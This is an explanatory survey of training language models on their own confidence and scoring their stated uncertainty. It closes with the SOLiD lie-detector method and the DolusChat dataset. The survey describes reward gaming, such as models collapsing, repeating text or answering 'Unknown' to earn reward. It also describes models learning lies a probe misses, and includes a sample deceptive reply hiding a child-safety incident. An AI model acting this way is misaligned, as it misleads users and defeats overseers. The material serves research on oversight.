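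### Turning certainty into a reward

One method is majority voting. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training treats the most common final answer as if it came from the key:

$$r_{\text{maj}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if solution } y \text{ ends in the majority answer to } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Voting needs short answers that a computer can compare, so it suits math better than code. As Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, two programs that do the same thing can look quite different.

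Other rewards use token probabilities, so they don't need a final answer. In the table below, $p_t(v)$ is the probability the model assigns to token $v$ at step $t$, $y_t$ is the token it wrote at that step, and $T$ is the length of the response in tokens.

| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$, where $H(p_t)=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$ | Few plausible next tokens at each step |
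| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | A response that was likely as a whole |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Tokens that were likely on average |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)$ | Next-token distributions far from uniform |

Some papers call the average log-probability "trajectory-level entropy". In the last row, $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability. The divergence from it is

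$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\Vert\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big).$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens, a uniform distribution has a self-certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. Self-certainty has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as the probabilities of the unlikely tokens shrink, whereas the token-entropy reward can't rise above zero. Intuitor, one of the best-known methods of this kind, uses self-certainty as its only reward.

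### Why training strengthens existing beliefs

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what majority voting does. It multiplies the probability of every solution that ends in the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the others alone, and then rescales. If the majority answer starts with a share $p$ of the model's probability, its new share is

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}.$$

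At $\beta=0.5$ the factor is about 7.4, so an answer with 60% probability rises to about 92%. If that policy becomes the new reference and training repeats, the probability rises to about 99%. The arithmetic is the same if that answer is wrong, in which case a correct answer that started at 30% would fall to 6% after one round and to 1% after two.

Using confidence as the only reward can raise accuracy and ruin calibration at the same time. For example, if a calibrated model gives its majority answer 60% of the time on each of 100 questions, 60 of those majority answers are right. Before training, a single sampled answer is right between 36% and 52% of the time, depending on how often the model samples the correct answer to the other 40 questions. After two rounds of training, a sampled answer is right about 59% of the time, because the model now nearly always gives its majority answer. But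 its confidence has risen to 99%, while its majority answers are still right on only 60 questions.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call this process sharpening. They prove that repeated updates push the majority answer's share toward 100% if the majority answer stays the same and each update makes some progress. To check this, they trained a model on four math problems, one at a time, with 1,024 sampled solutions per update. On one problem, the majority answer's share grew from 6.6% to 99.0% in 50 steps. Their argument that the other rewards also cause sharpening is less complete.

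With a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, training in the example above would stop at 92%, but the penalties used in practice are much weaker. He and colleagues used no KL penalty by default, and adding one with $\beta=0.005$ delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They attribute this to a conflict between the two objectives, but the formula suggests the simpler explanation that the penalty was too weak. At that value of $\beta$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^{200}$, so the penalty hardly limits the policy.

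### Early gains and three kinds of failure

For their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 math problems. They used GRPO with eight sampled solutions per problem and tested the model on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with majority voting worked as well as training with the answer key, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

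The training settings mainly affected how soon the collapse happened. Runs with 32 solutions per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 collapsed within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Sampling more solutions makes the majority answer more reliable, but it also pushes the model toward that answer more strongly. Splitting each batch into many tiny updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because the policy had changed since the rewards were computed.

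He and colleagues also compared majority voting with the four rewards in the table, tuning each one separately. The five rewards failed in three ways.

Majority voting and self-certainty degraded slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Voting depends only on the final answer, so a model can't raise its reward just by changing how predictable its wording is. Self-certainty depends on individual tokens, but He and colleagues consider it less aggressive than maximizing probability directly.

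Rewarding sequence probability produced very short answers. Every extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, so a 10-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token scores 0.35, while a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. The model can therefore increase its reward more by leaving out reasoning than by improving it.

Rewards based on token entropy and average log-probability led the model to repeat itself. Averaging over tokens removes the direct penalty on length, but the model can easily predict a phrase it has just written, so repeating the phrase raises the average log-probability without helping to solve the problem.

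How training fails depends on more than the reward formula. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B for 300 steps on a standard set of math problems. Training on token entropy failed first, followed by average log-probability and then self-certainty. The two entropy-based rewards again led to repetition, but the model trained on self-certainty began adding unrelated questions to its solutions.

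### When confidence and correctness must agree

Rewarding a model's confidence helps when the responses this reward favors are mostly right. He et al. tested this by training a model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model's confidence grew. On two others, where the highest-scoring sample was usually correct, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right. On the remaining problem, where the highest-scoring sample alternated between right and wrong, it changed from right to wrong.

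GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so the confidence signal has to rank right solutions above wrong ones within each problem, and keep doing so as the policy changes. A good AUROC across a whole test doesn't guarantee this, because a signal can separate right answers from wrong ones just by being higher on easy problems.

Even so, sharpening can do more than make a model repeat its majority answers. If it did only that, a trained model could not beat the original model's majority vote. He and colleagues used majority voting to train two models on the 30 problems of a 2024 math competition, without giving them the answers. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model's majority vote over 1,024 answers was right on 50.8% of the problems. After training, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. In another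 experiment, they trained a model on single problems where the reward mostly favored wrong solutions, and its answers to two unrelated problems changed from wrong to right. A model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one problem can improve or worsen its answers to others.

Sharpening toward a fixed majority also doesn't explain why accuracy falls so far. In that case, accuracy should level off once the model always gives its majority answers. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, construct a small example in which it rises and then falls. A model can begin its response in three ways. The usual opening leads to a wrong answer and has a probability of 80%, the opening that leads to the right answer has 19%, and a rare opening that leads to another wrong answer has 1%. What follows the opening is least certain in the usual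 case and most certain in the rare one. Training on self-certainty changes the probability of the right opening to

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{0.19\,e^{\theta}}{0.80+0.19\,e^{\theta}+0.01\,e^{2\theta}},$$

where $\theta$ starts at zero and grows with training. The right opening gains on the usual one at first, and its probability peaks at 51.5% when $\theta$ is about 2.2. But the rare opening gains faster still. By $\theta=5$ its probability is 88%, and the right opening is down to 11%. Self-certainty goes on rising throughout the decline. So confidence can be a good guide among the responses a model usually gives and still favor a rare wrong response over all of them.

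How long a model trains before collapsing partly reflects how well its confidence matched correctness at the start. For seven models, He and colleagues recorded the training step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards from majority voting agreed with the answer key. This ranged from step 14 to step 195 under deliberately harsh settings. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary training with the answer key.

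### Results on code

Jin and colleagues found much the same rise and fall when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They compared rewards from test cases with four certainty rewards. Three are in the table above, and the fourth was the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model trained with test cases reached 15.4% accuracy after 100 steps. Training with token entropy did better early on, peaking at 16.6% after 30 steps, but accuracy then declined. With self-certainty, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200.

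By step 100, all four certainty rewards had shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 or fewer, while the model trained on test cases still wrote about 5,300. In some longer runs, the responses instead grew to the maximum length. In both cases, the model's output had almost no variety.

The early gains look less impressive when compared with random rewards. When Jin and colleagues allowed longer responses during training, the model scored 18.5% with rewards from test cases, 15.2% with random rewards, and only 14.5% with the best certainty reward. A larger coding model, with 7 billion parameters, also did best with test cases, scoring 22.1% against 17.1% with the best certainty reward.

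Qwen3-4B was an exception. It reached 41.5% when trained with self-certainty, compared with 34.6% when trained with test cases, and the advantage lasted to the end of the 105-step run. On newer problems the two methods were about equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can use certainty without severe collapse. But the 7-billion-parameter model did not benefit, and in He and colleagues' math experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed sooner than the smaller one. The quality of a model's confidence on the task probably matters more than the model's size.

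### Remedies

One remedy for collapse is to train on fewer problems. Using majority voting, He and colleagues saw no collapse within 600 steps when they trained on 32 or 128 math problems, but training collapsed with 512 or more. Accuracy on competition problems improved even when they picked 32 training problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. They suggest that the model memorizes answers to a few problems without changing much elsewhere. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, training on 279 programming problems also slowed the decline, but self-certainty training still lowered accuracy from 16% to 10%.

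Another option is to stop training on self-certainty early and switch to test cases. After 50 steps on self-certainty and 40 more with test cases, the coding model reached 15.1%, close to the 15.4% it reached with test cases alone. Switching after 105 steps brought it to only 12.0%. A developer could therefore use fewer test cases by starting with self-certainty, but probably wouldn't get a better model.

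Lu and colleagues keep self-certainty as the reward but use it more selectively. Their method sorts a response's tokens from most to least certain and averages self-certainty within each of ten windows along that ranking. One response beats another if it scores higher in at least eight windows, so a few extremely certain tokens aren't enough for a response to win. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses to the same problem. Training ignores responses shorter than 550 tokens and skips problems on which all eligible responses earn the same reward.

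On 12 math and science benchmarks, this method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 39.2% to 45.3% by the end of training, while Intuitor's best checkpoint reached 43.5%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 24.0% to 39.2%, compared with 34.5% for Intuitor. Discarding responses at random did not have the same effect. When Lu and colleagues randomly dropped 40% of the responses from Intuitor's training, its accuracy on math problems peaked at 72.7% and ended at 15.1%. Their own method also declined slightly late in training, and its runs lasted only 115 steps, so it may only postpone the collapse.

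A separate judge provides information that the model's own certainty lacks. Ghimire and colleagues combine self-certainty with a process reward model, a second model that checks each step of a solution. They report average performance about 34% higher than Intuitor's on three math benchmarks. But when they trained on the judge's scores alone, measured accuracy eventually dropped while the scores rose, because the model stopped putting its final answers in the format the answer checker required.

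*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) combines confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, with known correct answers. Du, Li and colleagues first used confidence to judge solutions without any training. On a test of picking the one correct solution out of ten, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 27.1% of the time using confidence, and 16.6% of the time when they asked it whether each solution was right.

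They then used confidence to choose training pairs. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and they used an answer key to separate the correct solutions from the incorrect ones. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, kept the ten pairs with the largest differences in confidence, and trained the model on them with DPO. The correct solution was always the preferred one, so a confident error was never used as a good example.

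| Training | Choosing the correct solution | Solving math problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 71.2% |
| DPO on random correct–incorrect pairs | 29.2% | 73.0% |
| Pairs chosen by confidence, one round | 36.0% | 75.0% |
| Pairs chosen by confidence, two rounds | 38.7% | 71.4% |

Unlike training on confidence alone, this method made the model's confidence a better predictor of correctness. Most of the improvement came from choosing the pairs by confidence, since random pairs raised the first score by only about two points. But the model lost nearly all of its problem-solving gain in the second round, so a better confidence signal doesn't guarantee better answers. The method also needs the answer key that the other rewards in this section were meant to replace.

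Du and colleagues fine-tuned a different model on correct solutions only, and it learned more from low-confidence solutions than from high-confidence ones. This is another reason not to favor confidence for its own sake, because rewarding it would steer training away from the low-confidence solutions.

### What happens to the confidence signal

When a model is trained to maximize its own confidence, that confidence can stop indicating whether its answers are correct. In one of the Intuitor runs by Lu and colleagues, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on test problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In a milder run, accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%. Ghimire and colleagues tracked three certainty rewards during training and found almost no correlation between any of them and accuracy. A developer without an answer key would have had little warning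 that training had gone wrong.

Jin and colleagues showed how this happens in their code experiments by comparing the confidence of right and wrong solutions after 105 training steps. Training on certainty had raised confidence for both, so their scores overlapped more than in the model trained on test cases. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence because rescaling the scores can't separate overlapping groups.

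One example from Lu and colleagues shows the change on a problem that requires adding up the proper divisors of 284, the smaller numbers that divide it evenly. Intuitor's best checkpoint correctly listed them as 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142. The final checkpoint calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list, checked the list repeatedly and got the wrong answer. Average self-certainty was 101.6 for the wrong solution and 93.7 for the correct one.

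A model trained this way can learn to look more certain without having better grounds for what it says. A monitor that flags low-confidence answers would then flag fewer answers even as more of them became wrong, so it would miss false output. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the models were trying to deceive anyone. Rewards for stated confidence can avoid the incentive to look more certain if they compare the confidence with whether the answer was right.

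Most of this evidence comes from math and code, where a program can check each answer and an attempt that gives no answer counts as a failure. A model writing factual reports has more freedom and could raise its confidence by choosing familiar topics or making vaguer claims, which these experiments were not designed to detect. Sharpening also helps less when the model doesn't know a fact, because agreement among its samples can't supply it. The closest evidence on factual writing is the small drop in accuracy after Phi-3's second round of consistency training. That training used fixed pairs, so the result doesn't show how far accuracy would fall if confidence were the reward at every step.

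## Training a model to state its own confidence

A model can be honest about an uncertain answer if it also reports how uncertain it is, with a number or a hedge. Unlike rewarding answers for confidence, training this report doesn't push the model toward greater certainty. Training adjusts the report to match a target. One possible target is whether the answer is correct, which requires an answer key or a fact-checker. Another is the model's own measured confidence, which requires no outside labels.

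### Two targets for a confidence report

A model's stated confidence can match how often it repeats an answer but not how often such answers are right, or the reverse. Suppose a model repeats a misconception in 18 of 20 samples and states 90% confidence. That matches its sampling but is badly calibrated if answers like this are right only 30% of the time. A model that is right on about 30% of questions about little-known actors could instead state 30% for every one of them. Its reports would be calibrated, but they would be the same for answers it gives in 19 of 20 samples and answers it gives in 3 of 20.

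Researchers call agreement with the internal measure *faithful calibration*. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores a response with $N$ claims as

$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lvert d_n-c_n\rvert,$$

where $d_n$ is how decisively the wording puts claim $n$ and $c_n$ is the model's internal confidence in it, both between 0 and 1. One of its examples is the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961." If the first claim has a decisiveness and a confidence of 1, and the hedged date has a decisiveness of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.9, the score is 0.85. The formula doesn't include whether either claim is true.

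Here, a faithful report is one that matches an internal signal. Some papers use "faithful" differently. *Less Data Approximates More* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "confidence faithfulness" to mean that highly confident answers should usually be right, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also measures faithfulness against the truth.

### Scoring rules that reward candor

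To train reports against correctness, a developer needs a reward that doesn't favor exaggeration. A *proper scoring rule* grades stated probabilities so that stating the true probability gives the best average score. The best-known example is the squared-error rule, or Brier score. If a model states confidence $c$, it pays $(1-c)^2$ when the answer is right and $c^2$ when it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average cost is

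$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, so the average penalty is lowest when $c=p$. The logarithmic rule, which gives a penalty of $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, is also proper, but a rule that uses the absolute difference between the confidence and the outcome is not. The table gives the average penalties when the true chance is 0.7.

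| Stated confidence | Squared error | Logarithmic | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The model does best by stating 0.7 under both proper rules, but by claiming certainty under the plain difference. The logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty much more heavily than the squared-error rule, which makes it suitable for uses where a confident error is very harmful. However, a single confident mistake can then outweigh many good reports, so developers usually limit how close to 0 or 1 the confidence can get.

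### When giving up pays better than trying

These rules score only the model's stated confidence. Under the squared-error rule, an honest report receives an average penalty of 0.21 when the model has a 70% chance of being right, but no penalty when it is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore avoid any penalty by giving a useless answer with zero confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math problems and on questions about supplied documents. When either proper rule was the only reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

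Rewarding correct answers as well can remove this incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the squared-error penalty is then subtracted from the model's score. A model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right scores $p^2$ on average, which is never less than the zero points it would get for giving up by replying "Unknown" with zero confidence. If the penalty is doubled, honest reporting scores $2p^2-p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5, so the model does better by giving up on those questions. With the logarithmic penalty at full weight, giving up scores higher whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

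To see why the single-weight version works, consider a quiz in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering beats abstaining on average only if the chance of being right is above $t$. The model must state its confidence before it learns $t$, and it then answers only if that confidence is above $t$. Overstating its confidence makes it answer quizzes it should skip, and understating it makes it skip quizzes it should answer. Averaging the score over values of $t$, with more weight on low values, gives exactly the reward of 1 point for a right answer minus the squared error. A model that states its confidence honestly does at least as well on average as one that abstains, because it answers only when its expected score is positive. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is such an average, plus a possible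 bonus for right answers.

They tested these predictions on document questions after removing two sources at random, which left some questions without the evidence needed to answer them. The table gives accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
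| Correctness minus logarithmic cost | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the squared-error penalty reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up where it is unlikely to be right. The model withheld many answers it could have got right, along with the probable errors a developer might want it to withhold. Both badly weighted rewards reduced accuracy to zero on one set of math problems, but doubling the squared-error penalty had almost no effect on another. The formula therefore shows which behavior the reward favors, but not whether training will produce it. Accuracy stayed normal when the researchers gave the logarithmic rule about a fifth of the weight, so the rule itself isn't the problem.

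### Confidence scores in long answers

A biography can contain both well-known and doubtful facts, so one confidence score for the whole answer is not very informative. *LoVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model uses retrieved evidence to grade each sentence's accuracy on the same scale, and the confidence score should match that grade.

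They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It with DPO and with GRPO, each after supervised fine-tuning. The DPO version compares two copies of the same text that differ only in their confidence scores. The preferred copy has the fact-checker's scores, and the rejected copy has random wrong ones. The GRPO version uses a logarithmic reward on new responses, with a frozen copy of the model as the fact-checker. The next table shows how well Llama scored sentences in a fixed text. Rank correlation is 1 if the scores put sentences in the same order as their accuracy, and 0 if the two are unrelated. LUQ is an existing method based on repeated sampling.

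| Method | Calibration error, varied topics | Rank correlation, varied topics | Calibration error, biographies | Rank correlation, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.0% | 0.09 | 24.1% | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 21.5% | 0.57 | 29.5% | 0.64 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% | 0.51 | 25.8% | 0.56 |
| GRPO | 2.5% | 0.57 | 4.2% | 0.65 |
| DPO | 5.0% | 0.60 | 7.3% | 0.66 |

The untrained model's results are consistent with it giving a safe number out of habit. Its calibration error on varied topics was low, but its scores were almost useless for telling which sentences were accurate. The error quadrupled on biographies, where the usual number no longer fit. After GRPO or DPO, the scores were better calibrated and much more informative, and producing them took about a twentieth of the time that LUQ needed.

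The GRPO reward leaves room for giving up, by Tan and colleagues' standard, because its published code adds only a small bonus for accuracy. A certainly false sentence given a confidence score of 0 would earn about 31.6 points, while an honestly scored sentence with a 70% chance of being true would average about 28.6. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that the model was exploiting the reward. Responses were about as long, accurate and varied as before, and a check of 100 samples per method found no repetitive or formulaic text. The KL penalty and training for only one pass through the data may have kept the model from learning to give up.

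Two other results suggest that the scores reflect only part of the model's internal confidence. Averaging the DPO model's scores with LUQ's raised the rank correlation by about five points, so sampling provided information that the stated scores lacked. And when the researchers hid the scores of earlier sentences, the GRPO model's rank correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.43. They think the earlier scores help the model judge the current sentence. The drop may also mean that the model partly continues a pattern of numbers, or that the unfamiliar format affected its scores.

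### Separating confidence from accuracy during training

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang train a model to attach a confidence to each claim it makes. They train the model's confidence and accuracy in separate stages. In every stage, a fact-checker with access to retrieved evidence supplies the labels.

Liu and Wang first train the model on examples in the right format, then use reinforcement learning to encourage relevant, checkable claims. To improve calibration, they take the response with the worst Brier score out of four responses to the same prompt. A larger model rewrites that response's confidence scores and the reasoning behind them to fit the fact-checker's verdicts, leaving the claims unchanged. They then use DPO to favor the rewritten version over the original. Finally, they use GRPO with the factuality reward, which includes a fixed penalty for each claim.

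In this last step, the update skips the tokens that express confidence. The reward depends only on whether the claims are right, but GRPO normally reinforces every token in a successful response. If a response with many correct claims also contains "0.95" throughout, training would make "0.95" more common whether or not it suited each claim. Masking these tokens prevents this direct reinforcement, but the numbers can still change because the same weights produce both claims and confidence.

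Liu and Wang also tried to train accuracy and calibration together by adding the squared-error rule to the GRPO reward. About 95% of the confidence scores rose above 0.9. When most claims are correct, the rule barely penalizes a model for always stating high confidence. If 84% are right, always stating 0.95 gives an average penalty of 0.147, compared with 0.134 for always stating 0.84. GRPO also compares whole responses, and the difference in reward between two responses depends much more on how many claims are right than on how well the confidence scores fit the claims.

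On FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to produce false claims, joint training reached 83.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.620. The staged method reached 84.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.667, with a calibration error of 0.136. Before any training, token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.541 and a calibration error of 0.162.

On biographies, accuracy rose substantially, but calibration error increased from 0.124 to 0.189 and AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676. Liu and Wang attribute the base model's good calibration to its uniformly low confidence, which matched its low accuracy. That could explain the rise in calibration error but not the drop in AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the claims. The trained model's stated confidence was therefore no better at identifying errors in biographies than the original model's token probabilities.

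Some of the accuracy gain comes from leaving claims out. The system drops every claim with a confidence below 0.8 before writing the final answer, and prints the scores of those it keeps. A user can lower the threshold to get the doubtful claims back without retraining, which isn't possible if the model has learned not to produce them. The penalty per claim can also teach the model to leave claims out. When Liu and Wang raised it from 0.6 to 1.0, the model became conservative and its recall fell.

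### Learning to predict the model's own confidence

*Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConfSFT, which uses labels from the model itself. As the model works through a competition math problem, the method pauses its reasoning just before each "Wait" and prompts the model for the answer it would give at that point. The label is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. For example, token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.711, which the method rounds up to 72%.

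The model then learns to complete a sentence about its confidence in "the answer so far" with that percentage. It trains only on the percentage, not on the reasoning before it. After each round, the updated model solves new problems and provides new labels. The loss rewards the model for predicting its confidence accurately, not for being more confident, so the model lacks the direct incentive that led to collapses in self-certainty training.

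Hosseini and colleagues trained four models on 600 problems and tested them on math, science and coding. The models received no instruction to state their confidence during these tests, and they didn't do so.

| Model | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% | 65.2% | −11.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% | 60.1% | −10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 69.5% | −19.2% |
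| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.4% | 70.8% | −11.1% |

The models reasoned more briefly without a significant change in accuracy. On the validation problems, ConfSFT reduced Gemma's tokens by 11.7%, while training on the same labels shuffled among examples reduced them by only 0.1%. Training on labels for whether the current answer was correct increased them by 5.9%. Learning to predict confidence may shorten reasoning by helping a model recognize when more of it is unlikely to help. Before training, Nemotron wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence first reached 95%.

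This is mainly a test of efficiency. The only evidence on honest reporting is a check in which the researchers prompted the trained model with the same confidence sentence on new problems. Its predictions moved closer to the measured values and spread over more of the scale, so it wasn't just repeating the same number. This shows that a model can learn to predict its own token probabilities without an answer key, but not that it would report them to a user without being prompted, or that the percentages are calibrated, which Hosseini and colleagues don't claim.

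### Whether stated confidence matches sampling

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) test faithfulness more directly in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their model states its confidence in every sentence, and the reward depends partly on how closely that confidence matches the agreement among sampled responses. The reward also includes accuracy and calibration against the truth, so the method still uses outside labels.

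Their main addition is to have the model predict what share of its confidence scores will fall close to the measured values. If a response is more faithful than average for its group, a good prediction further strengthens the response's reinforcement. The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets. In the table, faithfulness is the match between stated and measured confidence, averaged across levels of measured confidence. The last column is the Brier score of the measured confidence, which is lower when that confidence better predicts accuracy.

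| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With self-assessment | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | With self-assessment | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

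For Llama, self-assessment made the model's reported confidence match its internal confidence more closely than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but that internal confidence predicted accuracy less well.

A model can also get a high faithfulness score by always stating the same confidence. If its measured confidence covers the whole range from 0 to 1, always stating 50% scores 0.75, and a constant can score higher if the range is narrower. Results at each level of measured confidence are better evidence. On trivia, the trained models' reports were about equally faithful at every level, while the original models did badly when their measured confidence was low. The gains also carried over from trivia to math, so the models probably didn't just memorize which trivia topics they found difficult.

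Good confidence scores can also hide a drop in accuracy. Liu and colleagues normally chose training questions for which the model rated its own faithfulness very high or very low. When they trained Qwen on random questions instead, faithfulness still rose to 0.76 and the Brier score improved to 0.18, but accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. They don't establish why, though the result resembles the giving up that badly weighted rewards can cause.

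Training can also make a model sound less certain without lowering its internal confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version trained to imitate long reasoning traces in math and science. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of the model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training. Confidence based on token probabilities rose from 0.74 to 0.79, and a measure that also used activations rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The model had learned to use phrases that express hesitation and self-correction, but these phrases were a poor guide to its internal confidence.

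Whether a report counts as faithful also depends on which confidence signal it is compared with. Across their experiments, Gani and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.63 between decisiveness and token-based confidence, but only 0.10 between decisiveness and agreement among samples. On a set of expert-level questions, one 32-billion-parameter model had an average confidence of 0.61 by token probabilities, 0.70 by sampling and 0.82 by the activation-based measure.

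## Labelling preference data with a lie detector

The training methods covered so far mostly target mistakes. A model can also misreport something it has correct information about, such as a fault described in its instructions. Confidence is a poor way to detect such falsehoods, because a model can be certain of a fact and still deny it. Cundy and Gleave of FAR.AI instead used a lie detector when building the preference data, then tested whether the trained model was honest or told lies that the detector missed. Both outcomes occurred, depending on the detector's true positive rate, the training algorithm and the KL penalty.

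### Choosing who reviews a response

Expert reviewers can expose most lies, but their time is expensive. In the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy says that closely checking one transcript from an AI coding agent could cost thousands of dollars. Cheaper reviewers are easier to fool, and ordinary training can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people misjudged a model's answers to questions 42.9% of the time before reinforcement learning from human feedback and 58.5% of the time after it.

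Cundy and Gleave call their method SOLiD, short for Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector. It starts with a small set of responses that expensive reviewers have marked as truthful or deceptive. The developer trains a probe to tell the two apart from the model's activations, then runs it on the rest of the data. An expensive reviewer judges each response that the probe flags, and a cheap reviewer judges the others. These judgments determine which response in each pair is preferred, and the developer trains the model on the pairs with DPO or GRPO, without using the probe again.

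SOLiD doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Low-cost reviewers still prefer a convincing lie to the truth, so the response with the highest reward is a lie that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge this and don't present SOLiD as the best available form of oversight. They study it because they expect developers to adopt something similar to save money. Even alerting reviewers when a response needs a closer look would amount to the same method.

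### The dataset, the detector and the judge

To test SOLiD, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated exchanges, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the text. In one exchange, the assistant is a smartphone app that recommends entertainment. Its instructions include an internal log of an incident in which a faulty filter led the app to recommend unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently, the truthful response describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that use of the app is growing.

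Counting a response as deceptive only if it contradicts something earlier in the conversation avoids arguments about what a model intends and lets a judge with access to the conversation check each response. The definition doesn't fit all of the data neatly, because the instructions for generating DolusChat asked for omissions as well as fabrications, exaggerations and minimizations, and a response that only leaves out an awkward fact may not contradict anything.

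Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of the pairs to build the detector: 2,925 to train it and 325 to set its threshold. They kept another 5% for testing the final models and used the remaining 58,500 pairs for preference learning. The detector is a logistic regression (a linear classifier) on the model's middle-layer activations at the last token of the response. On the preference data, its AUROC was 0.993. It wrongly flagged about 1% of truthful responses when set to catch about 91% of lies, and over 10% when set to catch more than 99%.

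The detector seems to respond to more than surface wording. In one example, a Russian translation of a lie still scored 0.9998 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing a few words of the original lie to make it true lowered the score almost to zero. But Cundy and Gleave wrote a lie by hand that scored only 0.07, so a model could in principle find such lies too.

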